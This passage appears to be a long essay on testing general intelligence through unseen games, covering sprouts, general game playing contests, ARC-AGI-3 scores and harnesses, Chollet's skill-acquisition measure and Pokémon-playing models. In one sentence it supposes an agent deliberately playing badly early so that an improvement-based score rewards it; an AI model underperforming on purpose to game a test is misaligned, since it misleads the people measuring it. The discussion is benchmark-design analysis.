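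Sprouts needs only pencil and paper. One player draws some dots, and the other decides whether the player who moves last will win or lose. On each move, a player draws a line between two dots and adds a new dot along it. Lines may not cross, and no dot may have more than three lines. A game that starts with $n$ dots has $3n$ places where a line can end. Each move uses up two of them and adds one, because the new dot already has a line on either side, so the total falls by one. Since a move needs two free places, the game lasts at most $3n - 1$ moves, or 8 if it starts with three dots.

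Sprouts is a good choice. Like chess, it has two players and a winner, but it has no pieces or squares, and play depends on which dots lie in the same region of the paper. Designers who had prepared for every board game they could think of might still have given their system no way to represent those regions. However, people have been writing about sprouts since the late 1960s, and some of that writing is almost certainly in the training text of today's language models, so the game is no longer new to them.

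### Playing from the rules alone

Stanford University started a contest of this sort in 2005. Stephenson, Piette and colleagues (2019) describe how it works in *Ludii as a Competition Platform*. The programs receive the rules of a game they haven't seen before, written in a formal notation called the Game Description Language (GDL), often 30 to 120 seconds before play starts. They then typically have 5 to 30 seconds for each move. The top eight programs from a preliminary round advance to playoffs, where a match usually consists of three different games.

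Suppose that two players take turns to remove one or two sticks from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stick wins. Most of a GDL description of this game would look like this:

```
(role red)
(role blue)
(init (pile 4))
(init (turn red))

(<= (legal ?p (take ?k))
    (true (turn ?p))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (minus ?n ?k ?m))

(<= (next (pile ?m))
    (does ?p (take ?k))
    (true (pile ?n))
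    (minus ?n ?k ?m))

(<= (next (turn blue)) (true (turn red)))
(<= (next (turn red)) (true (turn blue)))

(<= terminal (true (pile 0)))
(<= (goal red 100) (true (pile 0)) (true (turn blue)))
```

The arrow means "if", and a question mark indicates a variable. Under the first rule with an arrow, player $p$ may take $k$ sticks if it is $p$'s turn, the pile has $n$ sticks, and $n$ minus $k$ is some number $m$. GDL has no built-in arithmetic, so the description must also list the seven subtractions that can come up, such as `(minus 4 1 3)`. A few more lines would let the other player wait and give the remaining scores. A program would face the same game if someone replaced "pile" and "take" with nonsense words, so knowing English doesn't help.

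The first winners of the contest built evaluation functions automatically from the rules, much as Metagamer had. CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with a method that needs even less knowledge. It plays out many complete games from the current position, at first with more or less random moves, and records who wins. In the stick game, a player facing four sticks wins 75 percent of random games after taking one stick and 50 percent after taking two. Taking one is the right move because it leaves three, and the player can then take whatever the opponent leaves.

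Random games can be misleading, since a real opponent will look for the best reply. CadiaPlayer therefore remembers the moves it has tried in a tree, and at each step of a new simulation chooses the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}$$

The symbols mean the same as in AlphaZero's formula, which also uses a neural network's probability for each move, but CadiaPlayer had no such network. As results come in, the search tries the opponent's successful replies more often. If the player takes two of the four sticks, the opponent can win at once by taking the other two, so the estimate for that move falls from 50 percent towards zero. CadiaPlayer also kept an average result for each move, wherever it occurred in the simulated games, and favoured moves with high averages in later simulations. In noughts and crosses, it could learn this way that the centre square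 is valuable.

Nobody could have tuned CadiaPlayer for the particular games it won, so tuning, the usual explanation for strong play by a system without general ability, can't explain its wins. The wins also count against Wilkins's prediction about brute force, because CadiaPlayer relied heavily on computing power. But its designers could prepare for games in GDL as a class. The basic language covers only games without chance or hidden information, and Stephenson and colleagues note that most of the contest's games were variants of familiar board games and puzzles. Chess itself is practically unplayable in GDL because a program takes so long to work through its rules.

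In a contest that began in 2014, programs played simple video games without being given the rules. They received only the current state of the game and had to act every 40 milliseconds. In the planning tracks, they could ask the software to simulate the result of an action. The learning track did not allow this, so programs had to learn what an action did by trying it.

### Drawing games at random

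In these contests, somebody still had to choose the games. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, suggested leaving much of the choice to chance. They started from a formal definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes the environment. The sum covers all environments a computer could simulate. Each extra bit in $K(\mu)$ halves an environment's weight, so simpler ones count more.

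Nobody can calculate this number because no general method finds the shortest program. The definition also ignores how long an agent takes to think. Schaul and colleagues proposed a practical version for games written in a description language. The tester draws games at random, favoring those with shorter descriptions and those that take less computing time, and averages the agent's scores. The estimate becomes more accurate with each game.

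Schaul and colleagues give an agent a fixed amount of time for each game and let it decide when to stop practising and start playing for a score. If the score measured improvement, an agent could cheat by playing badly at first, and if every attempt counted, it would have to be too cautious to learn much.

The description language strongly affects which games come up. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in GDL but six lines in Ludi, a more specialised language for board games. Suppose noughts and crosses takes 100 bits in some language and a simple chase game takes 130. If the two need equal computing time, the tester will draw noughts and crosses $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times as often. In a language designed for arcade games, the chase game might have the shorter description and come up far more often. Schaul and colleagues recognised this bias and suggested holding separate contests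 with different languages.

They also expected the objection that most random games would be meaningless. They replied that every agent fails at an impossible game and every reasonable agent succeeds at a trivial one, so the ranking would depend on the remaining games. This is correct, but the test could be very slow. If only one game in a hundred separates strong agents from weak ones, the tester needs about a hundred times as many games. They suggested that automatic checks could remove some of the useless games beforehand.

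Schaul and colleagues conceded more to the objection that games would test only a narrow part of intelligence. They thought the breadth of the test depended on the language used to describe the games. They also said that an agent able to play both Go and poker at a high level would arguably be more generally intelligent than anything that existed in 2011. DeepMind's Student of Games, published in 2023, played both strongly, and chess as well. But it needed separate training for each game, and few people would call it more than a narrow system.

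### ARC-AGI-3 and its games without instructions

Schaul and colleagues complained that the Stanford contest favoured reasoning over learning because it gave programs a complete description of each game. The best-known current test of unseen games gives programs neither the rules nor the objective. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes this test, which came out in March 2026. The test is the third version in a series that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains relative to the built-in knowledge and experience it is given.

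The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to discover by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The 2008 subscriber who suggested sprouts thought that learning by observation would be "impossibly slow", even for noughts and crosses.

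The foundation set up its own studio to invent the games. The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games and left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. They wanted a random player to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed the first level of each game to be easier.

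The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration, with a total of 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). It kept another 110 games secret, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a public contest. The secret games are harder and mostly work differently from the published ones, so practising on the published games should help only a little.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person might well fail at some of them.

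For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is $h$ and the system completes the level in $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A system that uses fewer actions than the baseline can get slightly more than 100 percent for a level, but not for a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as the baseline on each, gets $\frac{6}{15} \times 0.25$, or 10 percent, for the game.

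Squaring the ratio penalises systems that just try everything. In a 2025 preview contest, the winner scored 12.58 percent with a network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the states it had reached. Both systems explored as much as possible to try to find a winning combination by chance.

Scores rose very quickly during 2026. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies, while the provider's own harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps.

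| Date of result | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the July result, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the test's own software was holding its models back.

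ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyzes the September result. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions than even a system that could solve the games. Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that it made up for each game.

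The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The people in the study received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but cost much more per game.

An inability to learn may also not fully explain the low scores from March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of published ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the secret games, completed every level of all five. The foundation had argued that perception wasn't the main obstacle, because models could solve some of the original grids with the right handmade strategy. The results on the text versions suggest that perception was at least part of the difficulty.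 However, these versions were based on the easier published set, and the conversion to text removed some of the spatial puzzles.

### Claims that AI fails at new games

In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the foundation's analysis of 160 games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 1 percent. Those errors did not prevent GPT-6 Astra from doing well four months later.

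Julian Togelius, one of the three researchers behind the 2011 proposal, made a broader argument with colleagues in a 2026 paper, which NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises. They argue that systems which learn by trial and error become experts at the exact game they trained on, and can fail if its colours change. Search programs are more flexible but need a fast, accurate simulator, which most video games can't provide. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and when they do well at famous ones, it is usually with help from software that people built for that game.

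The part about language models is out of date for short puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on games it had never seen, using a harness with nothing specific to any of them. Togelius and colleagues also thought that language models had no way to build up and refine knowledge as they play. Astra does this to some extent by keeping notes, at least within a single game.

But Togelius and colleagues asked for more than ARC-AGI-3 tests. They want a system that can learn any new video game in about the time a skilled person would take, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or huge numbers of simulated games. The foundation's designers aimed for ARC-AGI-3 games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, and the games wait for the player to move. A modern video game may require quick reactions and skills that take several days to build. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished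 Pokémon FireRed, which is a long game, but it came out in 2004 and people have written many guides to it. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show whether a current model could finish a long game that has just been released.

Other researchers are trying to test models on a much wider range of games. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes an open-ended evaluation of machine general intelligence with human games. This avoids one of the problems with random sampling, because people rarely make and play meaningless games. However, it is biased towards games people enjoy, and a model's training text will often include instructions for popular games and discussions of them. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) uses the older general game playing format to study how language models reason. Both papers appeared in February 2026, before the large rise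 in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so any failures they found need checking again with newer models.

### Preparing for a whole class of games

A team that can't prepare for a particular game can still prepare for games of that kind. The foundation thinks this happened with the first two versions of its test, which used coloured grid puzzles instead of games. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this for millions of puzzles. A secret puzzle will then probably resemble something from training. As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to the test's colours even though the prompt didn't mention the colours or name the test.

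Some invented figures show how much preparation matters. Suppose a system with a broad ability to learn would pass a test of unseen games with probability 0.9. A system without that ability might pass with probability 0.05 if nobody had prepared it for such games, and 0.6 if it had trained on a million similar ones. The system with the ability would then be 18 times as likely to pass as the unprepared system, but only 1.5 times as likely as the prepared one. Outsiders don't know how many games of the ARC-AGI-3 type the leading companies generated for training between March and September, so they can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

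In the public contest, the preparation was open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open-source language model on a single graphics processor. Its agents test possible rules of a game with short series of actions and record in files which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. It had to work out each game for itself, but a person had decided how it should investigate an unfamiliar game, and deciding how to do that is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

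Defenders of testing with unseen games can answer that as a class of games grows, preparing for it becomes harder to distinguish from general ability. A team that prepared its system for every game people might invent would have taught it to learn games. This seems right, but ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of that range. All its games use the same kind of grid and the same few controls. A test that also included sprouts, card games and long video games would be much harder to prepare for.

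The testers can also keep changing the format, though each format may not stay difficult for long. The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for about five years, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months.

### From rule-bound games to open-ended work

Even a system that could learn every game might be poor at other things. Wilkins conceded in 1991 that games don't naturally raise some basic problems of AI, including communication, interpreting sensors and modelling one's surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 does require the player to model its surroundings, but its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

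Office work provides a more direct check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. That includes Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities and also lead the December table for ARC-AGI-3. A model can evidently learn unfamiliar games faster than most people and still fall short at a job. This is only one employer's standard, though, and a model that misses it can still do a lot of useful work.

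The contest's organisers see more transfer in mathematics. According to Faisal, they point to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and to Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They think both proofs drew on abilities that ARC-AGI-3 also tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. Both problems were far harder than any game in the test, and no one could have given the models the answers in advance. However, a computer can check a proof, just as it can score a game.

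The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas. The benchmark will need a way to score ideas its designers never thought of. Games don't have this problem because their rules determine who has won.

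## How to separate a system's ability from its designers' preparation

Keeping a game secret until the test begins limits how much anyone can prepare for it. It is too late to do this with chess, because its rules and famous games are in the training text of every large language model. To learn anything about general ability from a chess result, one has to estimate how much of the result came from preparation. Preparation here means all the built-in knowledge, tuned heuristics, practice and training data that the system received for the task before the test.

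People disagree about how much credit for a system's chess belongs to its designers and how much to its method. Those who say that tuned play proves little give most of the credit to the designers, while those who think strong game-playing systems advance general intelligence give more of it to the method.

### How designers can buy skill

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that designers who know a task in advance can make a system as skilled at it as they like by building in knowledge or supplying training data. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at new tasks.

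A program can do well on an intelligence test because its programmer worked out how to solve the problems in advance. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those psychologists give to people. Its programmer had looked at the puzzles, found a general way to solve them, and coded it. A person who does well on such puzzles probably reasons well about other things, but the program could do nothing else. Chollet writes that in cases like this "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's".

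To show how data can produce skill, "On the Measure of Intelligence" describes a large table that lists situations in a video game with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With enough entries the program could play very well, although it can only copy actions from similar situations. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, was much more sophisticated but had a similar weakness. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find reliable ways to beat it.

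Chollet applies this to the old hope that a strong chess machine would need the general abilities that people use. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities they could have used to learn something else. A machine can play well without those abilities if people work out how to build it for chess, as Deep Blue's builders did. In Chollet's view, neither Deep Blue nor what its builders learned could be applied beyond chess and similar board games.

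Whenever a computer does something that seemed to need intelligence, critics say that it isn't really thinking. The writer Pamela McCorduck called this the AI effect. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence was in the researchers' work on the program.

Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, no one had found a use for AlphaZero outside board games, but DeepMind has since adapted AlphaZero's methods to multiplying matrices and proving theorems. So he was too quick to conclude that we learn nothing about generality when a system masters a game with unlimited data.

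### The measure, term by term

Chollet's measure is a formula for skill-acquisition efficiency, the idea behind the ARC-AGI tests. He distinguishes between the learning system and the "skill program" it produces for a task. With AlphaZero, the training procedure is the system, and the finished chess player is the skill program.

He measures information by the length of computer programs. $H(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $H(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input. If $y$ contains most of $x$, then $H(x \mid y)$ is small.

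Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill at a task, and let $M_0$ be the system before training. The priors are the share of the solution that the system contains from the start:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M_0)}{H(S)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts, so teaching a system French would hardly raise its priors for chess.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training. If $M_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives then,

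$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \bigl[H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t)\bigr]$$

Each term measures how much the new data could reduce the information the system still lacks. When a slow learner fails to absorb some of this information and meets it again later, it is counted again, so $E$ can be greater than 1. Data that only repeats what the system has already learned adds nothing.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training leaves for the system to work out. Let $B$ be the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in the training situations. Then

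$$G = \frac{H(S \mid B, M_0)}{H(S)}$$

If the test only repeats the training situations, $B$ already solves it and $G$ is 0. Because $M_0$ also appears in the formula, $G$ is small when the designers have built in the answer.

The full measure is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_C p_C\,\frac{G}{P + E}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the required skill at task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value people place on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training $C$ that gets the system to that level, each weighted by its probability $p_C$, so a system that succeeds only half the time loses about half its score. The formula then averages over all the tasks in the chosen range.

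### A tuned engine and a slow learner

Some invented numbers show how the measure treats tuning. Suppose that the shortest program that plays chess at club level in a reasonable time is 10,000 bits long, and set $\omega_T\theta_T$ to 1. Three systems all reach club level every time:

| | Tuned engine | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors, $P$ | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Experience, $E$ | 0.02 | 2.90 | 0.90 |
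| Generalisation difficulty, $G$ | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $G/(P+E)$ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The engine's designers built in all but 200 bits of the solution, and the engine gets the rest from a few practice games. The two learners start with only 1,000 relevant bits. The slow one misses most of what it could learn from each game, so it needs 29,000 bits of experience, while the fast one needs 9,000.

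The slow learner scores ten times as high as the engine. The engine scores low because its designers left it almost nothing to work out. Its large priors don't lower its score relative to the fast learner's, because the formula divides by $P + E$, which is 1 for both.

Playing far above club level does not raise the engine's score in this version of the measure. Chollet also defines a version based on the highest skill a system can reach. Even if that version tripled the engine's score, the slow learner would still be well ahead. The gap grows if we average over ten games. An engine that cannot learn the other nine drops to 0.001, while a learner that does equally well at all ten stays at 0.10.

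### Why nobody can calculate the exact score

The length of a working chess program is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Finding the exact minimum would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually finish. Setting a time limit would solve that problem in principle, but there are about $10^{3010}$ programs of 10,000 bits, far too many to test.

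The phrase "in a reasonable time" in the example raises another difficulty, because the definition of $H$ ignores running time. A very short program can play perfect chess by following every line to the end of the game, though Shannon calculated that this would take $10^{90}$ years. If that program counts as the solution, any system that contains the rules already has nearly all of it. AlphaZero would then have priors close to 1, and so would a beginner who had just read the rules. Chollet treats efficiency in computing time separately, but the formula isn't much use for chess without a time limit.

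He offers the measure as a guide for research and says other definitions may be equally valid. In practice, it works best as a checklist for finding out what the designers built in, what the system learned from, and how far the test differed from both.

### What four chess players start with

The table applies these questions to four kinds of chess player.

| Player | Built in for chess | Experience before the test | Main source of its skill |
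|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned engine, such as Deep Blue | Legal moves, about 8,000 features of positions, an opening book, endgame databases | Statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games | Programmers and grandmasters |
| Self-play learner, such as AlphaZero | Exact rules, a tree search, inputs shaped like a board | 44 million games against itself | The training method |
| Language model with chess in its training data, such as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Probably nothing in the design | An unknown number of recorded games and chess books | Other people's games and a general training method |
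| Learner given only the rules | Nothing before the rules arrive | Whatever practice the test allows | The system's own ability to learn |

How the players rank depends on which kind of preparation one counts. In Chollet's terms, AlphaZero's designers replaced priors with experience. AlphaZero had far less built-in chess knowledge than Deep Blue, but it trained on 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one hour per game without a break.

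Ability and preparation are hardest to separate in language models because the companies that make them rarely say how much chess is in the training data. Observers have to guess from the models' chess ratings, as with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The fourth player, the learner Heger had in mind, would provide the best evidence. A current language model cannot be that player because it has already read about chess. Programs that play from formal rules come closer, but they generally play other games.

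### The harness as preparation

With general models, people now do much of the tuning in the harness. Its builder decides what the model gets as input, what it keeps in memory, and when it should stop to plan or call a helper program. Tuning a harness for one game is therefore much like writing chess-specific rules for OpenCog's inference control.

The best-documented case is Pokémon, a series of adventure games in which the player explores a large map, solves puzzles and trains creatures to fight. In 2025 an Anthropic employee livestreamed Claude playing Pokémon Red, and Joel Zhang, an independent software engineer, did the same with Google's Gemini and the almost identical Pokémon Blue.

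The harness in Zhang's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) read the character's position and other facts directly from the game's memory, drew a grid over each screenshot, and gave Gemini a text map that filled in as Gemini explored. Separate copies of Gemini planned routes through mazes and worked out how to push boulders onto switches. Another copy criticised the player's decisions every 25 turns. Zhang wrote that the text map made up for current models' inability to build mental maps as people do. He also asked readers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

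Many people compared the two runs anyway. Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?*, reported that Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. He argued that this did not show which model was better, because Gemini's harness gave it more detailed labels and a map. A friend of his had tried models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI without a refined harness, and all had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins.

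Gemini finished the game in May 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) reports that this run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness, and that a second run, in which the harness stayed the same throughout, took 406.5 hours. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the halved time can't be attributed to the improved harness alone.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a blog post from 2026, reports that Gemini finished Pokémon Blue again around March of that year with less help. It no longer had the map, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the data on which squares it could walk on, though it could still write its own programs to find routes. So the original harness had supplied abilities that the 2025 model lacked, and a newer model could finish the game without much of it.

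Claude's progress is harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 spent months stuck on boulder puzzles near the end of Pokémon Red, apparently because it could not recognise the switches on the floor. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. By then the developer had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and had removed a critic and some hints that earlier models had. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, which suggests that better vision made the difference. But nobody had run Opus 4.6 with the new harness, so this is only a likely explanation.

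Anthropic later showed Claude Fable 5 finishing another game in the series, Pokémon FireRed, from screenshots alone. That removed most of the harness but not the training data. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze ran a similar test and read the model's reasoning. The model named an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. In a sequel, *The Brave Wanderer*, Qingze kept the model and harness but switched to a fan-made game from January 2026. This is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of preparation, since a memorised guide to FireRed is much less useful in a different game.

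### Separating the model from the harness

The livestreams changed too many things at once. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares models and harnesses more systematically on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first major opponent. It describes each setup by the form in which the model receives the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any extra training.

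Without a harness, leading models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed, or got stuck in conversations. With the researchers' own harness, Gemini 3 Flash finished in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes for an average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished with that harness, but took between 6 and 21 hours. General-purpose coding harnesses worked poorly because the models lost track of where they were in the game.

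These results show why we can't simply divide the credit between model and harness. A model gets about 0 percent without the harness, and a harness gets nothing without a model. The useful comparisons change one part at a time, either testing different models in the same harness to learn about the models or testing one model in different harnesses to learn about the harnesses.

Widely repeated numbers often ignore this. In September 2026 many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses, and admits that its own earlier coverage had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent. The new model therefore accounts for 54.9 points of the difference, and switching Astra to OpenAI's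 harness accounts for the other 37.2. (The split might be different if one changed the harness first.)

### How test organisers handle harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation excluded custom harnesses from ARC-AGI-3's official ranking at launch because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published by The Decoder, describes a test with Duke University that supported this decision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

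But a plain harness can hide what a model can do. OpenAI found in July 2026 that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record became too long, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its ordinary products already used these settings, which contained nothing about any particular game.

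That makes them quite different from the handmade harness in the Duke test. A useful check is whether the same harness also helps with a game its builder has never seen. Chollet's definition of priors leads to a similar answer because it counts only information about the solution to the task. Under that definition, a tool with the route through a maze built in counts for far more than a better memory, because the tool contains most of the solution and the memory contains almost nothing about how to solve any one puzzle.

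ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Under its testing policy, it labels each score with the harness used, either the standard one or the company's own. The tests normally don't allow extra tools, such as code execution, and the organisers declare any exceptions. Systems that outsiders have built around a model go on a separate community ranking, which the organisers mostly do not check.

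Scores from two harnesses are more informative than a score from one. ARC Prize found that Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best score in the standard harness. Astra could evidently learn these games, but this depended on retaining its earlier work.

A model can also build part of the harness itself. In *AutoHarness*, researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code and revise it after feedback from text games. The code prevented every illegal move in 145 games, and with it Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. People still designed the process for writing and revising the code, but the game-specific work counts as the system's own. That work resembles the inference control that OpenCog's developers hoped their system would learn for itself.

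### Whether any intelligence starts without preparation

Heger had raised a more basic difficulty in April 2008, six months before the thread about chess. He argued that any useful intelligence must have strong assumptions about the world built into it. Suppose a robot has ten sensors, each either on or off, and its best action could depend on the last five readings from every sensor. There are $2^{50}$ possible histories, and trying one action in each would take about 36 years at a million per second. Doubling the number of sensors squares the number of histories. A robot can learn in a reasonable time only if it starts with assumptions about which differences it can ignore.

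Heger argued that learning how to learn does not remove the problem, because the procedure that does this learning needs its own assumptions. The system must ultimately start from something it did not learn. It also cannot discover from experience that a method it never considers would work better.

Chollet agrees with most of this. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two methods of finding the best answer do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. One method can do better than another only on problems that fit its assumptions. He concludes that people's ability to learn comes from built-in assumptions.

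Chollet justifies dividing by a system's assumptions in a measure of intelligence by separating assumptions about how to learn from knowledge about the world. He regards the first as part of intelligence itself and thinks a fair test has to take the second into account. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. AlphaZero's board-shaped inputs, for example, could count as knowledge of chess or as a general assumption that nearby things affect each other. His formula handles this reasonably well, because a broad assumption contains little information about the solution to any one task. Heger's argument rules out a system with no preparation, but we can still distinguish a few broad assumptions from thousands of chess-specific ones.

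People also come to a chessboard prepared. Chollet draws on research in child development suggesting that we are born with some understanding of objects, other beings with goals, small numbers and space. All of these help a beginner, who expects a piece to remain the same piece when it moves and assumes that the opponent wants something. People also gain years of experience from school, everyday life and other games. A machine that starts without any of this has more to learn than a child.

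This is a good reason not to demand that a machine start from nothing, but it doesn't make Deep Blue's preparation equivalent to a person's. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess in particular, and a child can use the same preparation to learn cooking or geography. For fair comparisons, Chollet recommends tests that assume only knowledge close to what people are born with and that avoid language, familiar symbols and games people may have practised, including chess. Such tests still leave some differences in preparation between test-takers, because an adult who tries an unfamiliar puzzle has had decades of practice at solving problems.

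### Judging how a system learned its skill

In a comment on *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011), Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, suggested looking at how a system acquired its skill instead of trying to quantify its preparation. One test the post discusses is entering an ordinary American home and making coffee. Loosemore said a system that passed would interest him only if it could also show a history of learning the skills involved. He conceded that this was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make it more rigorous.

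Goertzel thought the idea was sensible but that people could cheat. A programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it a little at a time. The programmer could even claim that this was a good model of child development, since the brain also gains new functions as it matures. In chess, a programmer could make a strong engine blunder often in its first hundred games and then gradually reduce the blunders, so that its record looked like a student's progress.

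We might learn little about a system's generality even from a real learning history, like AlphaZero's. Loosemore's proposal is more useful for ruling out hard-coded skill than for showing that a system can learn other things.

A tester who can repeat the training could catch the simplest version of Goertzel's cheat, because the hidden skill does not depend on practice. The tester could have one copy of the system practise ordinary chess and another practise a variant in which the knight moves three squares and then one. If the system is really learning, each copy should improve most at the version it has practised. If the learning is faked, both copies will get better at ordinary chess, or the second will fail at the variant. Programmers who knew about the variant could build in that skill too, so the tester would have to choose it after they had finished their work.

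## Whether one task score reveals general ability or progress toward it

Even if a tester has ruled out every trick and is satisfied that a system learned chess for itself, they don't know what else the system can do. Most of us would guess that a person who plays chess well is also clever at other things, and psychologists have measured how accurate that guess is.

### Chess skill and cognitive ability in people

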